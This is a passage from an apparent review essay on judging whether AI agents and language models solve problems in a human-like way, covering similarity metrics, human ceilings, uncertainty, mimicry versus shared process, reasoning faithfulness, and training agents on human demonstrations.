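| Average gap | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.75 |

Agent X is closer to people on average, but Agent Y has the smaller gap, because Agent X strayed on the task where nearly everyone did the same thing. Giving such tasks more weight is reasonable, since departing from a route that everyone takes is more unusual than departing from one of many. But the result can then depend on a few tasks. Chi and colleagues add one millionth to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so if eight people happened to take identical routes, an agent at a distance of 0.1 would have a gap of 100,000.

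Cutting each pair of records to the length of the shorter one can reward an agent for stopping early, and it also affects the gap. The agents' records were much shorter than people's, so agent–human comparisons mostly cover the beginning of a task, while human–human comparisons cover more of it. If people agree more at the beginning than later, the human–human distance is too large for a fair comparison and the agents' true gaps are above 2. Cutting each pair of human records where the agent stopped would solve this, but the agent's missing ending would still need a separate score.

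None of the four agents chose its actions at random, so we don't know how their distances from people compare with a random solver's. Suppose a machine's distance from people is 0.50 and people's distance from each other is 0.35, for a gap of 0.50/0.35 = 1.43. If a random solver's distance from people is 0.80, the machine is two-thirds of the way from random to human, (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.35). If that distance is 0.55, the gap is still 1.43, but the machine is only a quarter of the way, (0.55 − 0.50)/(0.55 − 0.35).

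The ceiling also depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or groups. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments. They looked at answers rather than steps, but their way of finding a ceiling is widely useful. They split the participants at random into two halves, measured how well one half's average answers predicted the other's, and repeated this 100 times. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the average *R*² (the share of variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for) was 0.93 for text experiments, compared with 0.59 for the best model.

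This ceiling applies to averages, and two individuals would agree much less than two groups do. A machine's average over many runs should therefore be compared with a group's average, and a single run with a single person. Comparing a single run with the group ceiling makes the machine look less humanlike than it is, while comparing an average of many runs with the agreement between individuals makes it look more humanlike.

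Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new averages had an *R*² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.84 is a more realistic ceiling, because the new participants differed from the original ones as participants in any later study would.

### When people use several strategies

Robert Siegler's *The perils of averaging data over strategies* (1987) is a well-known warning about averages. A popular theory held that young children add by starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller, so 5 + 3 takes three counts. It predicted average solution times well. But when researchers asked children how they had solved each problem, most reported using at least three different methods, and the children reported this one on only 36% of trials. The predicted times fitted those trials very well and never fitted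 the others.

Averaging across people is sometimes harmless. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* gives the example of people who all search a remembered list one item at a time, but at different speeds. Their average time still rises steadily with the length of the list, and the slope is their average time per item. The average becomes misleading when people use different procedures.

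Suppose ten people do a four-step task on a computer. Five use only the keyboard (K K K K) and five use only the mouse (M M M M). Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 have one person from each group, so the average normalized edit distance between two people is 25/45, or 0.56. Three machines do the same task. The first always uses the keyboard, the second alternates (K M K M), and the third uses only the keyboard in half of its runs and only the mouse in the other half.

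| Machine | Average distance from people | Distance from nearest person | Difference in mix of actions | Difference in mix of whole routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always keyboard | 0.50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Alternates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half and half | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The difference in the mix of actions is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Chi and colleagues use. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The last column is the share of the machine's runs that would have to change for its routes to match people's.)

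All three machines have a gap of 0.50/0.56, or about 0.9. By this measure, they resemble people more than people resemble each other, even though the second machine does something no person does.

Kümmerer and Bethge (2021), in *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, found the same problem in research on eye movements. They simulated viewers who looked at four objects in a fixed order but sometimes jumped to one at random, then scored several models by how closely their paths matched the viewers'. A model that never made the random jumps scored 7–8% better than the model that had generated the data. A single orderly path can be closer, on average, to the viewers' paths than those paths are to each other. A gap below 1 may therefore mean only that the machine is too predictable. Kümmerer and Bethge recommend scoring next-step predictions by log-likelihood instead, because no wrong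 model can then beat the true one on average.

Comparing a machine with a composite of many people can hide the same mistake. In the cow-herding game, bin Kamruddin and colleagues divided the field into squares and marked those that contained more than ten points from human paths. They then scored a player's movements by how much of the player's path fell in marked squares. A player who followed one common route halfway and then switched to another would still score well. If the game recorded positions fifty times a second, as it did for the choice of cow, one person could mark a square by pausing in it for a quarter of a second.

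The distance to the nearest person detects the alternating machine. Research on eye movements often uses this score. *Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained Models are Zero-Shot Human Scanpath Predictors* (2023) compares each simulated path with only the closest human path. *Scanpath Prediction on Information Visualisations* (2021) reports both the average and the best match, and includes scores between real viewers as a reference. The nearest person is likely to be closer in a larger sample, so the ceiling should be each person's distance from their own nearest neighbour. A machine that always imitates the same unusual person would still get a perfect score.

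To find out whether a machine behaves like people in general, the investigator has to run it many times and compare the whole range of its routes with the range of people's routes. In the table, only the half-and-half machine passes this test. Comparing the mix of single actions isn't enough, because the alternating machine matches people's mix perfectly. In addition to time warping, Guo and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the least total change needed to turn one collection into the other. Comparing the variation among the machine's runs with the variation among people's is also useful. In *Moving Out* (2025), a study of players who move objects together, paths from 36 people varied more than those from a trained agent.

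### Failed attempts and repeated attempts

All of Chi and colleagues' human recordings were successful, but COGENT completed only 24 of the 43 tasks, the standard agent 20, and the agent prompted to act like a user 19. Part of the distance between agents and people therefore comes from comparing failed attempts with successful ones. On the 14 tasks that all three agents completed, COGENT was still closer to people than the standard agent was (0.469 against 0.535), but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

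Limiting the comparison to successes creates a different problem because the remaining tasks are easier, which leaves less room for solvers to differ. People needed 21 to 23 actions on average for the tasks each agent completed, compared with 30 for all 43 tasks. The best solution is to collect people's failures too and compare them with the machine's, since two solvers who get stuck at the same point may have more in common than two who succeed.

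People also vary from one attempt to the next. If the same person's routes on two occasions are 0.30 apart and different people's routes are 0.35 apart, very little of the disagreement between people reflects lasting differences in how they think. Variation within one person is difficult to measure because people remember problems they have solved, so the second attempt usually has to use a similar problem with different numbers.

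Another of Chi and colleagues' datasets illustrates how noisy one person's data can be. Forty-two people repeatedly rated seven states, such as effort and frustration, while working at a computer. Chi and colleagues ranked the correlations between these states by strength, first using the early part of each session and then the whole session. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 for the group but only 0.69 for a typical individual, even though the whole session included the early part.

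Machines are much easier than people to test repeatedly. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared profiles of how often agents performed different kinds of action, with each profile based on a separate set of 25 runs. Two profiles of the same agent were typically 0.06 to 0.07 apart, while profiles of different agents were 0.15 to 0.24 apart. A difference of 0.15 between agents is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of runs.

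### How uncertain the score is

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in a similarity score by bootstrapping. With 43 tasks, they draw 43 at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once, and recalculate the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, they report the range of the middle 95% of the results. Chi and colleagues drew whole tasks rather than single recordings, because recordings of the same task tend to be alike and treating them as independent would make the range too narrow.

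To compare two machines, the investigator should bootstrap the difference between their scores on the same tasks, which removes the variation that arises because some tasks are harder for both. COGENT's distance from people had a 95% interval of 0.467 to 0.557, which overlaps the standard agent's interval of 0.527 to 0.660. On the same tasks, however, COGENT was 0.084 closer to people, with an interval of 0.020 to 0.147, which excludes zero. The interval for the difference between their gaps includes zero. These intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, but each agent did each task only once, so we don't know how much the scores would change in another run.

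Differences between machines are often too small to measure. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped an earlier comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people, they confirmed that people agreed with each other more than with the models, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. Even with 400 trials, the interval for one pair of observers was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the earlier study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. That many trials is feasible for pictures that take a second each, but not for puzzles that take several minutes, so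 studies of problem-solving will usually have to combine many people and many tasks.

### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a machine solves problems in a human-like way should report the raw score, how it divided and labelled the steps, and how it handled records of different lengths. It should also give, for comparison, the scores of a random solver and an efficient one on the same tasks, and the human–human score over the same part of the record. Readers also need the number of people per task, the success rates of people and machines, and a separate result for attempts with the same outcome.

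Researchers should always report an average distance alongside the distance to the nearest person and a comparison of the range of routes taken by the machine and by people. This requires running the machine several times per task. Uncertainty intervals should account for the choice of tasks, people and runs. Most of this adds only a few columns to a table. If researchers also publish the trajectories, others can recalculate the score with a different floor, ceiling or measure.

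## Whether a high score shows human-like reasoning

A machine that does well on all these checks comes much closer to people's routes than a random or an efficient solver does, and its routes vary about as much as people's. It may have reached its answers by a process like theirs, or the match may be *mimicry*, reproducing the observable form of human steps without the process that generates them in people.

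### The argument from coincidence

The case for a shared process is that many separate details are unlikely to match by chance. In the Game of 24, Machine 2 made the same false start as the person. A solver that picks legal calculations at random has one chance in 23 of starting with 4 + 6, then one chance in 12 of continuing with 2 × 10, so it would make this false start about once in 276 attempts. The chance of such a solver matching a person's false starts on three puzzles with similar odds would be about one in 21 million.

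Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of a shared process because solving the puzzle doesn't require them. If the machine also found the same problems hard and gave up at the same points, a shared process would explain all of these matches. Without one, each match would need its own explanation. Newell and Simon used much the same reasoning when they presented GPS as a theory of a student's thinking.

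The calculation assumes the details are independent, but often they aren't. A solver that has reached 1, 2 and 10 will always choose 2 × 10 if it picks the result nearest to 24, so matching both steps may be hardly better evidence than matching the first. Even when chance is ruled out, other explanations remain, such as copying.

### Other ways to get a match

Different procedures can produce the same trajectory. A program could store one person's recorded trajectory for every puzzle and play it back. It would match that person perfectly, including false starts, without doing any arithmetic, so it wouldn't be strongly equivalent to the person. A language model trained on many people's worked solutions could be doing something partly similar.

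A flexible model can also match people because it could have matched almost anything. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a theory's close fit to the data is weak evidence unless we know which results it could not have fitted. A straight line fits any two points, for example, so its fit to two points is no evidence that the relationship is linear. Roberts and Pashler also asked how precise the data were and whether the results that the theory ruled out had been likely.

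*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives a similar principle. If a method had practically no chance of finding flaws in a claim, results that agree with the claim are poor evidence for it. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that this principle is especially important for opaque models with many adjustable parameters, which include every large language model.

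### The likelihood ratio

Both arguments fit into one formula, Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the machine shares the human process, at whatever level of detail the investigator has chosen. After a high score, its probability is

*P*(*H* | high) = *P*(high | *H*) *P*(*H*) / [*P*(high | *H*) *P*(*H*) + *P*(high | not *H*) *P*(not *H*)]

As an invented example, suppose we give *H* a probability of 0.2 before the test. The machine has a 0.9 chance of a high score if *H* is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. A high score then raises the probability of *H* to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

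Now suppose the machine was trained on records of people's steps, giving it a 0.85 chance of a high score through imitation alone. The probability that it reasons like a person, given a high score, is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.68), or 0.21, so the same score now provides almost no evidence of human-like reasoning.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the score if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. It is 9 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. When the ratio is close to 1, more of the same evidence hardly helps. Ten independent tests with a ratio of 1.06 would raise the probability of *H* from 0.2 to only about 0.31, while two with a ratio of 9 would raise it to 0.95.

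An investigator can also reduce the ratio without noticing, by trying many prompts and reporting only the one that makes the machine look most human. If each of 20 prompts has a 10% chance of giving a high score by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The reported score is then about as uninformative as one that comes from imitation.

### What a mismatch shows

Many researchers accept the view, stated in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), that if a machine and a person behave differently, they have different mechanisms, but if they behave alike, they may or may not have the same one.

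Sun and colleagues tested a theory that people first decide what kind of choice they face, then weigh the options accordingly. Someone buying jam in a farm shop may think of it as a treat and care more about quality, while someone in a convenience store may think of it as a staple and care more about price. The study asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, with some prompts suggesting a treat and others a practical purchase. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so, so a comparison of choices alone would have made them look human.

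The theory also predicts that thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this on ten of the models, with five types of prompt. Both sensitivities changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, close to the 25% expected if each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' mechanisms differ from people's.

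The conclusion depends on the comparison being fair. Sun and colleagues did not give people the same questions. They took their predictions about people from the theory and from earlier experiments, and they acknowledge that their prompts may differ from the ones used in those experiments. The mismatch could therefore mean that the theory is wrong about how people would answer these questions. In other studies, a mismatch could come from the interface, as when a machine has a crop command that people lack, from slips of the mouse, or from differences between two attempts by the same person.

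Bayes' rule also applies to low scores. The table keeps the starting probability of 0.2 and adds a hypothetical case in which a machine that shares the human process has only a 50% chance of a high score because of noise.

| Situation | Chance of a high score if *H* is true | Chance if *H* is false | *H* after a high score | *H* after a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
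| Machine trained on human steps | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Noisy record | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Sun and colleagues' asymmetry, that a low score is more informative than a high one, holds for a machine trained on human steps. When the record is noisy, a high score is more informative, because noise often hides a real similarity but rarely creates a false one. A mismatch is strong evidence only if the investigator has good reason to think that a machine using the human process would have passed.

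### Solving times

Distinguishing a shared process from mimicry requires a test that a model that only imitates human writing would probably fail. Solving time is a good candidate because written text doesn't record how long its author spent thinking. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues used it in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), giving the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer.

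MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a comparison of people and reasoning models on seven types of problem, ranging from arithmetic to ARC puzzles. The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens (words and parts of words) in the working, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware. Training rewards reasoning models for correct answers, not human-like timing, so any agreement between token counts and human times would be unintended.

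Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found a correlation of 0.97 between people's average time and the average length of DeepSeek-R1's working across the seven types of problem. But this rests on only seven points, and almost any solver that writes out its steps will write more for an ARC puzzle than for a sum. Within each type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so the length of the working accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. The within-type result is more informative because it compares problems of the same kind.

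Reading time could explain some of the agreement, since people take longer over long questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length in a study of reasoning to the best explanation. Question length had a correlation of 0.669 with people's time, but after the researchers removed its effect from both measures, the model GPT-OSS-120B still tended to write more on the questions that took people longer.

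The agreement doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 50 items made from invented words. The model o4-mini wrote more about items that took people longer, but overall the results did not support a general link between the length of models' reasoning and the time people took.

Critics have also objected to inferring process from timing. According to Hu and Wang, Marin Dujmović used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can show similar patterns without sharing a mechanism. Both take longer to travel farther, for example. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found similarity at the rational level, which concerns how much effort a problem deserves, and not at the algorithmic level, which concerns the procedure for solving it. This is a reasonable defence, but in making it they give up the claim that matters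 most for process similarity, that machines and humans use similar procedures.

Another critique, by Ivan Vankov and his colleagues, found that GPT-OSS-120B could write lengthy working for 2 + 2, and that changing its reasoning-effort setting made little difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that the model had learned to be wordy. Hu and Wang varied the same setting in two models and found that the correlation with people's times hardly changed, which they interpret as a sign that the agreement is stable. However, the setting also hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic, and Hu and Wang write in their methods section that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in that case.

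The arithmetic results are better evidence against Vankov's explanation. The models wrote more for the harder version of a sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain by wordiness alone. But any solver using the usual method needs more steps when a sum has an extra number or a carried digit, so these results don't favour a specifically human process.

In a more useful experiment on imitation, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller models that had learned to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's working. The first phrase of their title, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, refers to a man who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgot how to walk.

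| Model | Average correlation with people's times |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without long reasoning | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models, before imitation | 0.53 |
| Corresponding models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 |

Training models to copy another model's reasoning made their output lengths match people's solving times less closely. Such models had nearly the same mix of reasoning steps as DeepSeek-R1 when researchers applied Schoenfeld's labels, so comparing lengths with times can detect a difference that the labels miss. Copying people's reasoning might have a different effect. Ordinary models, with no training in long reasoning, scored 0.53, so most of the agreement was there without that training, perhaps because written solutions to harder problems are usually longer.

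The correlation fell, so the imitators must have lengthened some answers more than others, in a way that didn't follow difficulty for humans. Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitators multiply the length of their original answers by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. That would leave the correlation unchanged, because they calculated it from the logarithms of the lengths, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm.

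### Altered problems

Changing a problem can also expose a machine that only mimics people, provided it was trained on human solutions to the original but not to the new version. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 7 make 28 in the same way that 1, 2, 4 and 6 make 24. If Machine 2 shares the person's habit of adding the two largest numbers and doubling the result, it should try 4 + 7 and then 2 × 11. We would have less reason to expect this if it had merely learned one route from discussions of the Game of 24. People need to solve the altered puzzle too, because they might also change their approach.

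In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to individual scholars. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and divided each introduction into background, motivation, approach and solution. They gave a language model a researcher's papers on earlier topics, then asked it to reason as that person would about a problem from their most recent topic. The change of topic was meant to make copying the researcher's favourite methods and phrases less useful.

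Three senior PhD students rated the results for 100 of the researchers, using one paper from each. For comparison, they also rated versions in which the model had seen the researcher's other papers on the new topic.

| Model and papers supplied | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Simple imitation of past work | Tried to reproduce the thinking but failed | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
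| Qwen 3, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen 3, same topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, same topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

Gu and colleagues count both middle categories as behaviour-level imitation, so it made up at least 89% of outputs in every condition. The raters' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. Counting a failed attempt to reproduce someone's thinking as imitation is debatable, but the very low success rates don't depend on that classification.

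It is hard to say what success rate to expect, because the raters didn't judge the researchers' real introductions, or attempts by close colleagues, on the same scale. If a colleague would succeed only 5% of the time, GPT-5.1's 4% would look quite good. An introduction also may not show how the idea arose, because researchers write and polish it after doing the work, often with other people's help.

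The study's automatic ratings have a clearer problem, because they must partly reflect something other than similarity to the individual researcher, such as how well a model writes. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the researcher in several respects. GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 for sharing a researcher's basic assumptions even though it had no information about that person's work. Llama 3.1 scored 3.77 with the researcher's actual reasoning in its prompt.

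With this caution, the training results illustrate mimicry. Gu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 3 on all the researchers together, with a profile to identify each one. Compared with supplying a researcher's earlier papers in the prompt, training raised a measure of word overlap with the real text from 22.1 to 27.2 but lowered the rating for following the researcher's logic from 3.45 to 2.59. Someone who measured only the wording would have concluded that the model had become more like the researchers.

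### Interfering with written reasoning

If a machine's answer doesn't depend on what it writes beforehand, comparing that writing with a person's transcript may reveal little about how the machine solved the problem. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They often test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

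Suppose Machine 2 writes 4 + 6 = 10, and the investigator changes the 10 to 11. If the machine continues with 2 × 11 = 22, it is using the written result. If it continues with 2 × 10 = 20, it may be ignoring the text or may have corrected the mistake, as an attentive person would. Replacing the step with a different but correct one, such as 2 + 4 = 6, avoids this ambiguity because there is no mistake to correct.

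In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm called A*. Each step has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the written search is valid. Models trained only on correct searches sometimes wrote an invalid search and still found the right path. Models trained on searches that belonged to other mazes were about as accurate as those trained on correct ones.

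The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) takes such results to suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, not from its meaning. If so, a maze model could write text that closely resembles an A* search without using A* to find the path. The models were built for a single task, so the result may not apply to large models that learn by getting answers right. The paper sees little reason to expect these larger models to do better, since their training usually rewards the answer and ignores the text before it.

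*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that discouraged a small model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" as it reasoned. Its responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter, but its accuracy on a set of maths problems hardly changed at any level of difficulty. Someone coding the responses might easily take these words as evidence that the model was reconsidering its answer. The experiment is a good reason not to count "hmm" as a human-like step, although the model could still have reconsidered in other words.

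Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that removing half of the written reasoning barely affects a model's performance. This doesn't show that the model doesn't use the removed half, because written reasoning is often repetitive. A student could probably lose half of her rough notes and still finish the problem.

When a critic called models' working performative, De Varda and colleagues replied that people's accounts of their own thinking aren't fully reliable either, and that models' working need not reveal the process more clearly than people's spoken reports do. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a high similarity score means human-like reasoning. If neither record reflects the process behind it, agreement between them is evidence only about how people and machines describe their reasoning.

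### Examining internal states

An investigator can look for a machine's process directly, often with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to find when a model had settled on its answer. Models sometimes kept writing reasoning after their internal activity already indicated the final answer, and how often they did this depended on the task's difficulty. Stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In such cases, the later steps did not lead to the answer, so matching them to a person's steps could be misleading.

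Comparing a model's internal activity with the brain's is harder. *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 language models with electrical recordings from the scalps of people reading English or Chinese. The models' middle and later layers corresponded to a brain response associated with a word's meaning, which occurs about 400 milliseconds after the word. However, brain activity changed continuously, while activity in the models often changed in a burst near the end.

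This could be a real difference in how people and models process language, but it also depends on what counts as a step. Xiao and colleagues treated successive moments in the brain recordings and successive layers in the models as steps, but nobody knows how many milliseconds of brain activity a layer should correspond to. So researchers who look inside a machine still need to describe both solvers in comparable terms.

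### The reply that people match patterns too

Some researchers reject the contrast between mimicry and human-like reasoning because people often reason by matching a problem to familiar patterns. If they are right, a machine that is thrown off by a small change in wording might be behaving as a person would.

Earlier evidence came from Peter Wason's card puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an if–then rule. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that both people and several language models did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary, even though the logic was the same.

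Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the idea on everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems with two possible endings. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder", the intended answer, 79% of the time. Fewer than 1% chose "colder" when the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee.

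People gave the intended answer to 71% of the main set of problems. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose pattern of answers was most like theirs, gave it to 61%. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across 22 groups of problems, so mostly the same types of problem were hard for both. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, so people's mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. But some of the "errors" may be sensible readings of a very short story. If someone mentions a stew and then a stove, it is natural to assume that the stew will be heated.

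To find which parts of the model were responsible for the similarity, Studdiford and Lupyan then examined its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to changes in the relation being tested, such as "north of" becoming "south of", and others mainly to irrelevant changes, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random. Combined results from 15 models also showed that the heads responding to irrelevant content mattered most.

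This is much better evidence about the models than a correlation, because it comes from changing the suspected mechanism and observing the effect. But the heads that responded to content may simply be more important to the model as a whole. They tended to be in earlier layers, on which all the later ones depend, while the random heads could come from anywhere in the network. Switching off the content heads also made the model less accurate. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show whether they contribute specifically to human-like answers.

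The evidence about people is weaker, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of their brains. The experiment shows how these models produce human-like answers, but concluding that people produce them the same way means inferring a matching process from matching behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan's behavioural results do undermine the common argument that machines aren't reasoning as people do if they fail on a slightly altered problem. An investigator would first have to check that people succeed on the same altered problem.

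The reply also applies less well to the most capable models in the study. DeepSeek-R1 gave the intended answer 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both were less like people because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models may simply be better at matching patterns, but could not examine the models' internals to find out.

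## Whether similarity to human process is a good training target

Training DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 to resemble people more closely might have made them worse at Studdiford and Lupyan's problems, by teaching them the human mistakes they had avoided. Some developers still train machines on records of how people work. They may hope the machine will perform better, be easier for people to predict, take steps that are easier to check, or share human values. Each aim needs its own evidence, because a method that helps with one may not help with another, or may even work against it.

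### Learning from what people intended

ARC puzzles have provided one test of whether information about human problem-solving improves performance. In their study of mismatched actions, Kim and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict what comes next in a sequence of states and actions. They wanted it to learn what people were trying to do as well as what they did, so they labelled each action with an intention. As before, an algorithm inferred the intentions from popular states, and it labelled every action between two such grids with that pair of grids. During testing, the network had to infer the labels itself.

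The next table compares the network's accuracy with different kinds of label. In every row, the network also had information about which cells formed objects.

| Intention labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83.59% |
| The same meaningless label for every action | 84.12% |
| Labels taken at random from unrelated puzzles | 1.10% |
| Labels inferred by the algorithm | 89.44% |

The inferred labels raised accuracy by 5.85 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' later paper on the ARCTraj dataset reports a gain of 6–8 points from intention labels over "demonstration-only baselines", but gives no table of results. The original experiment supports only the bottom of that range, and its baseline included the object information as well as demonstrations. Without that information, adding the labels made the network less accurate.

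A gain of nearly six points is useful, but it may not come from similarity to human problem-solving. Each label identifies the next grid that many solvers reached, and near the end of a successful solution this is usually the answer. The network may therefore have benefited from aiming at useful intermediate grids, whether or not they came from people. Researchers could test this by replacing the human labels with subgoals from a program that searches for short solutions. The result with random labels shows only that misleading labels are harmful. Kim and colleagues also didn't report whether the network's routes became more like people's. They tested it on altered versions of ARC puzzles, which is an easier test than new kinds of puzzles.

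Raw human records contain a lot that a developer wouldn't want a machine to copy. Only 35% of the trajectories in Kim and colleagues' analysis had no wrong plans, unfamiliar tools or workarounds for missing tools. Removing these probably makes the records better training data, but it also removes part of the human process. In the Game of 24 example, a developer who deleted the person's abandoned attempt would train a copy of Machine 1, which never makes the person's mistake.

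### Teaching a robot hand to move like a person

Research on robot movement provides better evidence because it measures similarity and success together. Guo and colleagues trained simulated hands to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. For each task they had 25 recordings of people controlling the hand remotely. Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), reduces the recordings to a small set of typical movements, each several actions long. The agent learns by trial and error which movement to make next, and a decoder adapts it to the current situation. The reward depends on the task, not on how human the agent looks, but the agent can only choose movements derived from the recordings.

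Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. Their version, HiMAQ, first sorts the recordings into finer variations, then fits the typical movements to those variations so that the movements cover the recordings more closely.

Both studies converted distances into scores from 0 to 1. An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the human recordings as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no closer than a random agent. The table shows averages over the four tasks for three standard learning methods (IQL, SAC and RLPD), with and without MAQ or HiMAQ. "Plain copying" means predicting a person's next action from the current state. The two similarity columns compare the states the agent visited with those in the human recordings, and the last column shows how often judges who watched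 both the agent and the person mistook the agent for the person.

| Agent | Time-warping score | Wasserstein score | Success rate | Judges fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain copying | 0.16 | 0.32 | 11% | 24% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 39% | 32% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.67 | 0.65 | 68% | 38% |
| SAC | −0.50 | −0.16 | 19% | 18% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.59 | 28% | 33% |
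| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 32% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0.11 | 0.09 | 68% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 0.61 | 52% | 37% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 0.65 | 61% | 43% |

MAQ made all three methods much more similar to people. But the researchers measured similarity against only two or three human recordings per task, because they used about nine-tenths of the recordings for training.

The effect on performance depended on how good the agent already was. MAQ helped IQL and SAC, which rarely succeeded on their own, but it reduced RLPD's success rate from 68% to 52%. HiMAQ recovered some of that loss. IQL with HiMAQ matched RLPD's 68% while moving much more like a person, so human-like movement doesn't always reduce performance.

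But similarity doesn't seem to have produced the success. When Luqman and colleagues doubled the number of finer variations available to IQL with HiMAQ, its success rate rose from 48% to 68%, although none of its similarity scores changed by more than 0.05. Guo and colleagues found that the success rate of MAQ with RLPD rose from 25% for single actions to 52% for movements of nine actions, so planning in longer chunks may account for much of MAQ's benefit.

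The hammering task shows that similarity to human movement and task success can differ widely. RLPD drove in the nail every time, but its time-warping similarity score was −0.03, slightly worse than a random agent's. IQL with MAQ moved much more like a human, scoring 0.64, but its success rate was 0%.

### What the judges saw

In both studies, judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would be wrong half the time. In Guo and colleagues' study, which had 19 judges, the best agent, RLPD with MAQ, fooled them 39% of the time. In Luqman and colleagues' study, which had 22, the best was RLPD with HiMAQ at 43%.

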